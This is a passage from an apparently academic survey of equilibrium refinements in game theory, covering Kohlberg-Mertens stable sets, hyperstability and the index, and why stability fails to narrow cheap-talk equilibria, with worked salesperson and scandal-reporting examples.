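Trembles do not break the tie in the prize example, because the player gets 0 whatever mistakes he makes. Every value of p survives all trembles on its own. One might therefore hope that single equilibria are enough if trembles are the only test. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, discuss a game from the 1986 paper that shows they are not. Row can either collect 1 from column or play matching pennies with column for a stake of 2:

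| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **Heads** | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| **Tails** | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

If column plays heads with probability q, row gets 4q − 2 from heads and 2 − 4q from tails. Neither is more than 1, the payoff from exiting, when q is between 1/4 and 3/4. The equilibria are exactly the strategy pairs in which row exits and q is in that range.

Suppose row slips to heads more often than to tails. Column wants the coins to differ, so column would prefer tails. But if column always played tails, row would stop exiting and play tails too. An equilibrium near the original ones must therefore leave column indifferent, which requires row to choose tails deliberately just often enough to balance his mistakes. Row will do this only if his expected payoff from tails is exactly 1, which means q = 1/4. If row slips to tails more often, the same argument gives q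 = 3/4. No single q survives both kinds of tremble, and the minimal set that survives all trembles consists of the two equilibria with q = 1/4 and q = 3/4.

A set of equilibria can still predict a single outcome. In almost all games with a sequence of moves, if the payoffs at the ends of the tree can vary independently, all the equilibria in a component lead to the same outcome. They differ only in what players would do in situations that never arise. In the exit game, row exits whatever q is. Hillas and Kohlberg argue that row doesn't need a precise estimate of q to know that he should exit, so a theory has no reason to supply one. They admit that this argument has problems when there are more than two players, because a third player's best choice might depend on q, for example. They also see no way to make their interpretation formal.

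### What stable sets rule out

Payoff changes are a more demanding test than trembles, but Kohlberg and Mertens concentrated on trembles because they wanted to exclude weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. In one of their examples, row always does better with Top. Column gets 2 from either L or R if row plays Top, but 1 from L and 0 from R if row plays Bottom, so L weakly dominates R. A small bonus for column at (Top,R) makes R column's only best reply, so the hyperstable set still includes (Top,R). If row sometimes plays Bottom by mistake, L is strictly better for column, and the only stable set is {(Top,L)}. In general, trembles turn weak dominance into strict dominance, so no equilibrium in a stable set uses a weakly dominated strategy.

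Bottom changes the solution in this example even though it is strictly dominated and row never plays it. Without Bottom, column would have no reason to prefer L to R, and every mixture of the two would be reasonable. Kohlberg and Mertens considered requiring that adding a dominated strategy not change the solution, but they dropped the idea because it conflicts with excluding weakly dominated strategies, as Govindan and Wilson (2025) explain in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*.

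Stable sets also satisfy a form of forward induction, which means that players interpret an unexpected move as a rational choice whenever they can. Formally, a stable set still contains a stable set of the smaller game after one deletes a weakly dominated strategy, or a strategy that is not a best reply at any equilibrium in the set. The entry game in Pahl and Pimienta (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, shows how this works. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter, after which both choose A or B at the same time:

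| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **In, A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **In, B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, which is strict, player 1 enters and both players play A. In the other component of equilibria, player 1 stays out because player 2 would play B with probability at least 1/3. But player 1 would never enter to play B, since he gets at most 1 that way and 2 by staying out. So if player 2 sees him enter, she should expect him to play A and play A herself, and then he should enter.

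Trembles produce the same result. Suppose player 1's mistakes lead to "In, A" more than three times as often as to "In, B". Near the equilibria in which he stays out, he never chooses "In, B" deliberately, so player 2's only best reply when he enters is A. Player 1 then gets about 3 by entering, so no equilibrium remains near the component in which he stays out.

### Defects of the 1986 definition and Mertens's repair

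In the exit game, the 1986 definition selects only the equilibria with q = 1/4 and q = 3/4, so the set is disconnected. It also omits the backward-induction solution of the version in which row first decides whether to exit and, if row stays, the players choose heads or tails simultaneously. The second stage is ordinary matching pennies, so q = 1/2 in that solution.

The omission doesn't change the prediction here, because row exits anyway. But Kohlberg and Mertens published an example by Faruk Gul in which a stable set leads to a different outcome from the unique backward-induction solution. They regarded their definition as a first attempt.

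Adding the backward-induction solution would not be enough, because that solution depends on which of several equivalent trees one draws. Suppose that after declining to exit, row has a third option, which gives him the exit payment with probability α and otherwise plays heads. This option is redundant because it is a mixture of Exit and Heads. Backward induction now gives q = (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α), which is 1/2 for α = 0 and 5/12 for α = 1/2, and approaches 1/4 as α approaches 1. A solution that is unaffected by redundant strategies and always includes the backward-induction solution must include this whole range.

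Mertens published a new definition in 1989 and 1991 that keeps the trembles but imposes stricter conditions on the equilibria. Imagine plotting the equilibria of the perturbed games above the space of trembles. The 1986 definition requires only that some equilibria near the set lie above every small tremble. Mertens requires a single connected part of the plot to cover them all. The cover must also be robust, in the sense that no continuous deformation that leaves its boundary fixed can open a hole in it. (His formal condition uses homology, a branch of algebraic topology, because the version with deformations lacks one of the invariance properties he wanted.)

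In the exit game, any path from trembles that favour heads to trembles that favour tails passes through trembles that favour neither, where every q between 1/4 and 3/4 is an equilibrium. A connected part of the plot has to include all these equilibria, so the Mertens-stable set is the whole range, which contains the backward-induction solutions. Mertens's sets satisfy all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements, including connectedness, but the mathematics makes the definition hard to apply.

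### Checking hyperstability with the index

Hyperstability seems even harder to check, since it involves every payoff change in infinitely many equivalent games. The fixed-point index provides a shortcut. The indices of a game's components sum to +1. To compute a component's index, one can change the payoffs slightly to get a generic game and add up the indices of the equilibria near the component. Each of these is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of a Jacobian determinant.

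Govindan and Wilson prove in *Characterization of Hyperstability* (2004 draft) that a component is hyperstable if its index is not zero. Such a component survives small payoff changes in the game itself. Adding redundant strategies doesn't change the index, so the component also survives small payoff changes in every equivalent game.

The converse is harder. If a component has index 0, the indices of the equilibria near it cancel out, and slightly altering the map whose fixed points are the equilibria can remove them. But small changes in payoffs may not be able to produce that alteration. In 2002, Esther Hauk and Sjaak Hurkens found a game with an index-0 component that survives every small payoff change in the game itself. They conjectured that such components always fail to survive small payoff changes in some equivalent game. In 2005, Govindan and Wilson published a proof that a component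 has nonzero index exactly when it is *uniformly* hyperstable, meaning that a single bound on the size of the payoff changes works for all equivalent games.

Pahl and Pimienta prove Hauk and Hurkens's conjecture, without the uniform bound, for two-player games with a sequence of moves and generic payoffs. In these games, a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is not zero. In the entry game, the equilibrium in which player 1 enters is strict, so its index is +1, and the component in which he stays out must have index 0. We can therefore conclude that this component is not hyperstable without checking any payoff changes.

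The proof constructs a perturbation that eliminates the component. If player 1 enters, the game that follows has two equilibria that would make him regret entering. In one, both players choose B. In the other, player 1 plays A with probability 3/4 and player 2 plays A with probability 1/4. Their indices, +1 and −1 respectively, sum to zero, so it is possible to add redundant strategies to this game and change its payoffs slightly so that no equilibrium would keep player 1 out.

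Now suppose there is a small probability that the players must play that altered version immediately. Player 1 knows when this happens, but player 2 does not. If player 1 always stays out when he has the choice, player 2 moves only in the altered version, so they must play one of its equilibria there. But none of those equilibria would keep player 1 out, so he prefers to enter, which contradicts the assumption that he would stay out.

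The test is easy to use, but Hillas and Kohlberg question whether an index of 0 is a good reason to reject an outcome. Their example changes what happens after entry. Player 1 now chooses between U and D, and player 2 has three replies:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

(U,L) is strict, so the component in which player 1 stays out has index 0. In that component, player 2 plays C with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. But the component contains two separate sets that survive every tremble. In one, player 2 mixes L and C, and in the other she mixes C and R. She is indifferent between L and C when two thirds of player 1's entries are U. If his mistakes produce more U's than that, he sometimes chooses D deliberately to bring the share back to two thirds, which he is willing to do when C has probability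 2/3. If they produce fewer, he sometimes chooses U deliberately, and C has probability 1/3. The same argument works for C and R. Both sets are also stable in Mertens's sense.

Van Damme used this game in 1989 to argue that stability captures too little of forward induction. (U,L) is the only equilibrium after entry that gives player 1 more than the 2 he gets by staying out, so player 2 should infer from entry that he has chosen U. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that player 1 may be unsure whether she will play L or C. If she might play C, he could have entered to play D, so entry does not prove that he chose U. In their view, the index of 0 reflects two reasonable patterns of behaviour whose indices cancel when added.

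### Deriving stability from axioms

In 2006, Govindan and Wilson derived stability from two other requirements, which addresses the possible objection that surviving trembles is an arbitrary requirement because real players may not tremble in every conceivable way. First, redundant strategies must not affect the solution. Second, for every pattern of small mistakes, the solution must contain an equilibrium in which each choice is optimal given those mistakes. Any solution that meets both requirements contains a stable set, though not necessarily a minimal one.

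The second requirement still refers to every pattern of mistakes, so their 2025 paper replaces it with a weaker one, that each solution contain at least one quasi-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each choice is optimal against some pattern of vanishing mistakes by the other players, and players disregard their own future mistakes. Two further axioms require the solution to stay the same when strategically irrelevant strategies or players are added. In sequential games with generic payoffs, any solution that satisfies all three axioms selects only outcomes of Mertens-stable sets. Under stronger versions of the two axioms about irrelevant additions, the solution selects only outcomes of components with nonzero index. Govindan and Wilson also conjecture that Pahl and Pimienta's equivalence between hyperstability and a nonzero index fails for some finite games, so the index test may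 be stricter than hyperstability in general.

### Which property implies which

Every regular equilibrium is essential. If an equilibrium is essential, the set containing only that equilibrium is stable, because trembles are a special kind of payoff change. Neither converse is true.

A game with three players in a circle has an essential equilibrium that is not regular. Each player either stays or moves. Staying gives a payoff of 0. Moving adds 1 if the next player moves and subtracts 2 if the previous player moves. Suppose player 1 moves with positive probability. He is willing to do so only if player 2 moves at least twice as often as player 3. If player 2 never moves, then player 3 doesn't either, but player 3 would gain by moving because player 1 sometimes moves. If player 2 does move, then by the same reasoning player 3 must move at least twice as often as player 1, and player 1 at least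 twice as often as player 2, which is impossible. So the only equilibrium is the one in which everyone stays, and a unique equilibrium is always essential. It isn't regular, because moving also gives 0 when the others stay, so each player has a best reply that he never uses.

| Property the equilibrium has | Property it lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Regular | Everyone stays, in the three-player circle |
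| Stable on its own | Essential | Any p in the prize example |
| Nash equilibrium | Member of a stable set | (B,R) in the running example |

A component with nonzero index is hyperstable, and every hyperstable component contains a stable set. A component can also contain stable sets and have index 0, as in the game with replies L, C and R.

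## How can costless talk inform anyone, and does Kohlberg-Mertens stability narrow the answer?

Free messages create payoff ties. The simplest setting for these ties is a game in which one player talks and another acts, and some of these games have a continuum of equilibria.

### Messages, beliefs and babbling

A sender-receiver game starts with a state, a fact that the sender observes and the receiver does not. At first, the receiver knows only the prior, the probability of each state. The sender sends a message, the receiver sees it and chooses an action, and the payoffs depend on the action and the state. In signalling games generally, payoffs may also depend on the message, as when the message is an expensive diploma. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines cheap talk as the special case in which the message does not affect payoffs directly.

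After hearing a message, the receiver updates his beliefs by Bayes's rule. The posterior probability of a state is the probability that the state occurs and the sender sends that message, divided by the total probability of the message. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the sender always says "two" in state 2 and says it a third of the time in state 1. The receiver hears "two" with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, so his posterior probability of state 2 is (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4.

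The usual solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires that the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes's rule, that the receiver's action is optimal given those beliefs, and that in every state the sender sends only messages that give her the highest payoff.

An example from Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, shows why anyone would believe a free message. A firm must give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks both equally likely. Each cell gives Sally's payoff and then the firm's:

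| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally wants the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. The words are arbitrary. She could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the firm understood the code.

There is also an equilibrium in which the firm ignores Sally and gives her the undemanding job, which it expects to be worth 1.5, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Since nothing she says matters, Sally may as well say the same thing whatever her ability, so the firm has no reason to listen. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium of this kind. An equilibrium is informative if messages change what the receiver does.

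Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it. She then wants that job whatever her ability. If one message gave her a better chance of it than another, she would send that message in both states and the firm would learn nothing from it, so only babbling equilibria remain.

### Partly aligned interests

Most conflicts of interest lie between these two cases. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such intermediate conflicts in 1982, in a model where the state t is a number between 0 and 1. In their leading example, every value of t is equally likely, the receiver wants his action to equal t, and the sender wants it to equal t + b, where b measures her bias.

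Vague messages can be credible even though precise ones cannot, because the sender would exaggerate a precise report by b. Suppose b is 0.1 and the sender reports only whether t is below or above 0.3. The receiver then chooses 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of the reported interval. A sender at t = 0.2 would like the action 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she tells the truth. At t = 0.3 she would like 0.4, exactly halfway between the two actions, so she is indifferent.

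In this example each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three intervals would need a total length of at least 1.2, so no equilibrium has more than two. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, restate the general result that the number of different actions the receiver can take in equilibrium has a maximum, and that an equilibrium exists for every number from one up to that maximum. A larger bias lowers the maximum.

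This mechanism depends on the sender's preferred action varying with the state. The sender at t = 0.2 turns down the high action because it is too high for her state. A sender who always wants a higher action would never turn down the higher of two actions, so she can convey nothing about a one-dimensional state if the receiver has a single best action for every belief.

### A sender whose aims ignore the state

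Salespeople on commission, lawyers and candidates for office often want the same thing whatever the facts are. Their preferences are called transparent if the receiver also knows what they want. A given message gives such a sender the same payoff in every state, so she would never send it if another message gave her a higher payoff. An informative equilibrium must therefore make her indifferent among all the messages she uses.

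Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), found that she can always be indifferent in this way when the state has at least two dimensions and the receiver's action is his estimate of it. Their example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. The seriousness of each scandal is a number between 0 and 1, and all pairs of numbers are equally likely. The audience forms estimates a₁ and a₂, and the network's payoff is 4a₁ + a₂, so it wants to exaggerate both scandals, especially the first.

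Suppose the network reports which scandal is worse. If it names the second, the audience's estimates are 1/3 for the first and 2/3 for the second, and the network's payoff is 2. If it names the first, the estimates are reversed and its payoff is 3, so it would name the first even when the second is worse.

The two messages correspond to the two sides of a diagonal line through the centre of a square. Initially, the message that means "above the line" earns 1 less than the other. After the line rotates half a turn about the centre, it is back where it was, but the messages have swapped sides, so the message that first meant "above the line" now earns 1 more. The difference changes continuously as the line turns, so it is zero at some angle.

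Here that happens when the line has a slope of about 0.36. Playing up the second scandal then raises its estimate from 0.50 to 0.74 and lowers the first scandal's to 0.44. Playing up the first raises its estimate only to 0.56 and lowers the second's to 0.26. Either report gives the network 2.5. The audience learns something because playing up one scandal implies a concession about the other, and the slope of the line sets the size of that concession. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove this for any continuous sender payoff and any prior with full support, using the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, a result about continuous functions on spheres.

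The network gains nothing from talking, since it would also get 2.5 by keeping quiet. Whether a sender benefits from talking depends on the shape of her payoff. Without talk, the receiver's estimate is an average of the estimates that the messages would produce, each of which gives the sender the same payoff. If her payoff is quasiconvex, meaning that an average of two estimates never gives her more than the better of the two, talking cannot hurt her. A seller with two products has such a payoff, because she needs the buyer to like only one of them. If the buyer's values for the products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, naming the better one raises its expected value from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller doesn't care which one she sells, so she has no reason to lie.

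### Splitting the prior

Rotating a line requires a continuum of states and a receiver whose action varies smoothly with his belief. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, drop both assumptions and track the posteriors that messages produce rather than the messages themselves.

The posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior, and any posteriors and weights that do so can come from some sender strategy. An equilibrium is therefore a split of the prior into posteriors, together with a number s, such that at every posterior the receiver has a best reply that gives the sender exactly s. If he has several best replies to a posterior, he may mix them so that the sender's expected payoff is s.

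When the receiver has only two actions and the sender always prefers the same one, as when Sally always wants the demanding job, her messages cannot change what the receiver does. She is indifferent between two mixtures of those actions only if they are the same mixture. With three actions, a sure middling outcome can be as good for the sender as a gamble between a good one and a bad one, so different messages can lead to different responses.

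### The salesperson example

A salesperson knows which of two products suits a customer. Product 1 suits the customer in state 1 and product 2 does in state 2, and the two states are equally likely. The customer can buy nothing (action 0), product 1 (action 1) or product 2 (action 2).

| Action | Receiver's payoff in state 1 | Receiver's payoff in state 2 | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
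| **1** | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The game is Lipnowski and Ravid's leading example, where the sender is a think tank and the actions are reforms. The receiver's payoffs are from Steg and colleagues. Barton's version is about a salesperson, with commissions half as large.

Let μ be the receiver's posterior probability of state 2. He expects 3 from buying nothing (action 0), 4(1 − μ) from buying product 1 (action 1) and 4μ from buying product 2 (action 2). He buys product 1 if μ is below 1/4, product 2 if μ is above 3/4, and nothing in between. At 1/4 he is indifferent between product 1 and buying nothing, and at 3/4 between product 2 and buying nothing. Under the prior he buys nothing, and the sender gets 0.

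Telling the truth is not an equilibrium. The sender would earn 1 by reporting state 1 and 2 by reporting state 2, so she would report state 2 every time. But she can make the tempting message less informative until it is worth no more than the other one. In state 2 she always sends message 2, and in state 1 she sends it a third of the time:

| Message | Probability in state 1 | Probability in state 2 | Posterior on state 2 | Receiver's reply | Sender's payoff |
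|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | Action 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | Actions 2 and 0, half each | 1 |

After message 2, the receiver is indifferent between buying product 2 and walking away, so he is willing to do each half the time. The sender then gets 1 from either message and is willing to use them in the required proportions. The receiver gets 4 after message 1 and 3 after message 2, for an average of 10/3, compared with 3 under babbling.

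The sender cannot get more than 1 in any equilibrium. The posteriors must average to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/2 or lower, and no such posterior gives her more than 1. But she can get any amount s between 0 and 1. Suppose she sends the message that matches the state with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4, so that the posteriors are 1/4 and 3/4. The receiver buys product 1 with probability s after message 1, and product 2 with probability s/2 after message 2. The sender then gets s from either message. The receiver is indifferent after either message and gets 3, no more than if he had heard nothing, so only the sender gains from these equilibria.

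Even with a payoff of 1, the lower posterior can be anything from 0 to 1/4, while the upper one stays at 3/4. Barton singles out the version where the lower posterior is 0, which is best for both players.

Lipnowski and Ravid generalize the trick of weakening the tempting message. The sender can get a payoff s, higher than what she gets without talking, in equilibrium if and only if some split of the prior gives her *at least* s after every message. The split itself need not be an equilibrium. If a message gives her more than s, she can blur it, moving its posterior towards the prior until s is among the payoffs the receiver can give her there. In the example, full disclosure gives her 1 or 2, depending on the message, so she can get 1 in equilibrium.

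The sender would do better if she could commit in advance to a rule for sending messages. She could use the same probabilities as in the table, and the receiver, who is indifferent after message 2, could buy product 2 for certain. She would then get 1 a third of the time and 2 the rest, for an average of 5/3. Without commitment this fails, because in state 1 she would always send message 2. Lipnowski and Ravid show the difference on a graph of the sender's highest payoff at each belief. Commitment lets her reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph, whereas cheap talk allows only horizontal lines, since every message she sends must give her the same payoff. In games with finitely many states and actions, commitment is strictly valuable for almost every prior unless talk already gives the sender her highest feasible payoff.

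In some of these equilibria, the receiver does not need to randomize. Lipnowski and Ravid also study a broker who earns a fee φ per unit traded and advises an investor on how much of an asset to hold. Suppose the ideal holding is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the investor starts at 1/2. The broker can truthfully say whether the ideal is above or below 1/2, because the investor will trade 1/4 − φ in either case and the broker earns the same fee on purchases and sales. If no two actions give the sender the same payoff, as in the salesperson example, Barton observes that an equilibrium can include at most one pure action. Every other action the receiver takes must be a mixture with odds that give the sender the same expected payoff.

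### Why trembles remove almost nothing

The salesperson example has equilibria for every sender payoff from 0 to 1, so a criterion that discards some would be useful. A Kohlberg-Mertens stable set must survive every small tremble. In the previous examples, this requirement eliminated threats that nobody would carry out, but in cheap talk it rules out very little.

The best equilibrium of the salesperson example survives all trembles on its own. Suppose the sender in state 2 sends message 1 by mistake 2% of the time, and so sends message 2 with probability 0.98. The posterior probability of state 2 after message 2 stays at 3/4 if the sender in state 1 sends message 2 with probability 0.98/3, or about 0.327. She is willing to do this because both messages give her the same payoff. After message 1, the posterior probability of state 2 rises a little above 0, but the receiver still strictly prefers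 action 1. If he mistakenly buys nothing 5% of the time after message 1, the sender's payoff from that message falls to 0.95. He can give her the same payoff after message 2 by buying product 2 with probability 0.475, which he is willing to do because he is indifferent there.

The same adjustments work for every equilibrium with posteriors 1/4 and 3/4 and a sender payoff strictly between 0 and 1, so each of these equilibria is a stable set by itself. Because the players are indifferent, they can compensate for any pattern of mistakes. Trembles preserve the sender's indifference across states because they do not change her preferences, but a private payoff disturbance would break that indifference.

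Farrell had made the general point in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), which Steg and colleagues cite for the conclusion that refinements based on Kohlberg and Mertens's stability rule out almost no equilibria when talk is costless. Chen and colleagues give the reason. Most refinements for games with informed senders restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message, but when messages are costless, none of them need be unexpected. If an equilibrium leaves some messages unused, the sender can treat them as synonyms for one she does send, say message 2, and choose at random among them whenever she would have sent message 2. The receiver draws the same conclusion from each and responds in the same way, so the outcome doesn't change.

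Costly messages don't allow this. In the version of Sally's problem where she always wants the demanding job, suppose she can buy a certificate for 1.5. In one equilibrium nobody buys it, the firm would assume that anyone who did had low ability, and Sally always gets the undemanding job. The intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, rules out beliefs of this kind. A low-ability Sally gets 1 in this equilibrium and could get at most 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with the certificate, so she would never buy it. A high-ability Sally gets 0 in the equilibrium and could get 0.5 with the certificate. The firm should therefore conclude that a buyer has high ability and offer her the demanding job, but then a high-ability Sally would buy the certificate, so the equilibrium fails.

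The argument works only if one type is unwilling to pay the certificate's price and the certificate goes unused. The coin-toss trick cannot make the certificate a synonym for silence, because only the certificate costs money.

Giving the sender a costly signal in addition to cheap talk does not by itself make the standard refinements effective. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) lets the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model destroy some of her own money as a signal. It finds that condition D1, which requires the receiver to attribute an unexpected signal to the types with the most to gain from sending it, is still relatively ineffective, but that a stronger, monotonic version narrows the set of equilibria.

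### Stable outcomes when both players talk

Talk can also help players coordinate their plans when nobody has private information. *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games* (Banerjee and Weibull, 2000) shows that stability is just as permissive in this setting. The players send each other messages simultaneously and then play a two-by-two coordination game. In the earlier example of such a game, both players get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Its worst equilibrium is the mixed one, which gives each player 2/3, and its best gives each player 2.

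Now suppose ten messages are arranged in a ring and each player picks one at random. If the two messages are different and at most two places apart, the players use the mixed equilibrium. Otherwise both play A. Whatever message a player sends, four of the other player's ten possible messages lead to the mixed equilibrium and six lead to A. Every message therefore has the same expected payoff, 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 2, or about 1.47, so he is willing to pick at random. Banerjee and Weibull prove that arrangements like this survive every small tremble, so each is a Kohlberg-Mertens stable set by itself.

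With more messages and a wider or narrower neighbourhood, the same construction gets arbitrarily close to any payoff between 2/3 and 2. The stable payoffs are dense between the worst and the best equilibrium payoff, so stability does practically nothing to narrow the range.

Neutral stability, an evolutionary criterion, narrows the answer more. A strategy is neutrally stable if a small group of newcomers playing any other strategy cannot do better than the incumbents. In this game the neutrally stable payoffs are 2 and the numbers 2 − 1/n (1, 1.5, 1.67 and so on), up to a limit that depends on the number of messages. The intermediate payoffs come from a group of n messages whose users play A with anyone who sends a different message in the group and B with anyone who sends the same one. The ring is not neutrally stable, because newcomers could play A with each other where the incumbents use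 the mixed equilibrium.

### Refinements built for cheap talk

Messages that differ only in wording cannot be told apart by considering trembles, so Farrell gave the wording a role. He assumed that the players share a language, so the receiver understands an unexpected message such as "my ability is high" and only has to decide whether to believe it. A claim that the state belongs to some set is credible, or self-signalling, if the sender would gain from being believed in every state in the set and in no state outside it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible claim exists.

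Sally's first problem illustrates the criterion. When the firm ignores her, she always gets the undemanding job, and her payoff is 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. If the firm believed the claim "my ability is high", her payoff would be 2 with high ability and 0 with low ability. Only a high-ability Sally would want to make the claim, so it is credible and the babbling equilibrium fails the criterion.

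Farrell and Rabin also describe a game in which the criterion rules out full disclosure. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The firm hires her for that task if she reveals it, which gives her 2, and as a manager if she doesn't, which gives her 3. "I won't tell you" is credible in both states, so the equilibrium in which she reveals everything is not neologism-proof. That equilibrium can survive only if the firm treats her refusal to tell as a report about one of the tasks.

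The idea has some experimental support. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and that the credibility of the available claims predicted how senders departed from equilibrium.

But the criterion can reject every equilibrium. In Crawford and Sobel's example with b = 0.1, consider the equilibrium with actions 0.15 and 0.65, and suppose the sender announces that t is above 0.633. If the receiver believed her, he would choose about 0.817. A sender at 0.633 is indifferent between 0.65 and 0.817 because her ideal action, 0.733, is halfway between them. Senders above 0.633 therefore gain from being believed and those below do not, so the announcement is credible and the equilibrium fails. Babbling also fails, because an announcement that t is above 0.533 is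 credible there, so no equilibrium is left. Chen and colleagues note that this happens in the leading example whenever it has more than one equilibrium outcome. Announcement-proofness, a related criterion from Steven Matthews, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite, has the same defect, while Rabin's credible rationalizability eliminates none of the equilibria.

With transparent preferences, neologism-proofness has the opposite problem and accepts nearly every equilibrium. If the sender wants the same thing in every state, she would like the receiver to believe a given claim either in all states or in none. Only a claim that covers every state can therefore be credible, and it amounts to "treat me as if I had said nothing". Steg and colleagues observe that she gains from making this claim only if her equilibrium payoff is lower than her payoff from babbling. In the salesperson example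 babbling gives her 0, so every equilibrium from 0 to 1 passes. The criterion would matter if the commissions were deductions, so that she lost 1 or 2 when the customer bought something. Informative equilibria would then give her between −1 and 0, and any that gave her less than 0 would fail.

Andreas Blume took another approach in *Neighborhood stability in sender-receiver games* (1996). He perturbs the game and looks for equilibria that remain the limits of persistent ones. Persistence is a refinement that requires robustness to small changes in strategies within a suitably small part of the game. In games of strict common interest, equilibria that reveal the state completely meet this test, but equilibria in which the receiver ignores the messages do not. Blume has similar results for partial common interest, in which an equilibrium that sorts the states into groups can serve both players.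 Transparent preferences rule out such common interest, because a sender who wants to be taken for one group in one state wants the same in every state, so these results do not help to choose among the salesperson's equilibria.

Chen and colleagues propose a condition called "no incentive to separate", which an equilibrium satisfies if the lowest type of sender does at least as well in it as she would if the receiver knew her type. In Crawford and Sobel's model the lowest type is t = 0, which no other type wants to be taken for. With b = 0.1, she would like the action 0.1. If she revealed herself, the receiver would choose 0, which is 0.1 away from the action she wants. Babbling leads to 0.5, which is 0.4 away, so it fails. The two-interval equilibrium gives her 0.15, which is only 0.05 away, so it passes. At least one equilibrium always passes, and under a regularity condition only the most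 informative one does.

Chen and colleagues justify the condition by slightly changing the game, adding either a few senders who always tell the truth and receivers who always believe them, or a small cost of lying. They show that, under a monotonicity restriction, the equilibria of the changed games converge to ones that satisfy the condition. If we apply the condition to the salesperson example and treat state 1 as the lowest type, it selects the sender's highest payoff, because she could get 1 by revealing state 1 and only equilibria that give her 1 match that. But the choice of a lowest type is less natural there, because the salesperson would gladly reveal either state, since the customer buys nothing if he learns nothing. If state 2 were the lowest type, no equilibrium would satisfy the condition.

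## Why can no informative equilibrium be Harsanyi-stable when the sender's aims ignore the state?

A sender with transparent preferences informs the receiver only because she is indifferent between her messages and happens to send different messages in different states. A private payoff disturbance makes her slightly prefer one message, and if the disturbance is independent of the state, her message will be too.

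### Two ties that Harsanyi's theorem does not cover

As Barton puts it, Harsanyi's theorem requires each strategy that a player mixes over to be a strict best reply to some small variation in what the others do. Cheap talk with transparent preferences violates this condition in two ways, one mild and one severe.

The mild violation comes from relabelling. If "yes" and "sure" both lead the receiver to take the same action, neither can be strictly better than the other. A disturbance that favoured one of the words could make the sender use it much more often, perhaps only in some states. Merging the two words into one message fixes this, as does admitting only disturbances that don't depend on wording. Messages that lead to different mixtures of actions don't have this problem, because a small adjustment of the mixtures can make either message better.

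The sender's expected payoff depends on how often she sends each message, not on the state in which she sends it. In the best equilibrium of the salesperson example, she always sends message 2 in state 2 and sends it a third of the time in state 1. If the receiver's replies make message 1 worth v₁ to her and message 2 worth v₂, her expected payoff is v₁/3 + 2v₂/3. Whatever the receiver's replies, she would get the same payoff if she ignored the state and sent message 2 two thirds of the time. If v₁ and v₂ differ, she does better by always sending the more valuable message, and if they are equal, every strategy gives her the same payoff. An informative strategy is therefore never her only best reply.

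Merging strategies cannot solve this problem. The informative strategy and its uninformative counterpart give the receiver different payoffs, so they are not redundant in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense either. Only something that makes the sender care about the state can separate them.

### The theorem and its proof

Christoph Diehl and Christoph Kuzmics turned this observation into a theorem in 2021, for the model of Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which the receiver's action is his estimate of the state. The sender's payoff still depends only on the receiver's action, but the receiver no longer knows the payoff function. His belief over the set of possible functions is non-atomic, meaning that no single function has positive probability. The set also satisfies Condition (S): for any two different actions, at most one function in the set makes the sender indifferent between them. They proved that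 under these conditions no equilibrium with finitely many messages is informative. Steg and colleagues and Barton both start from this theorem.

The messages in any equilibrium lead to finitely many actions, and each pair of these actions leaves at most one type of sender indifferent. Since no single type has positive probability, almost every type has one favourite among these actions and sends only messages that lead to it, whatever the state. The probability that the receiver takes a given action is therefore the same in every state, so his estimate of the state, averaged over the messages that lead to that action, must equal his original estimate. These messages all lead to the same estimate, so each one leaves his original estimate unchanged. Every message therefore has the same effect, and the equilibrium is uninformative.

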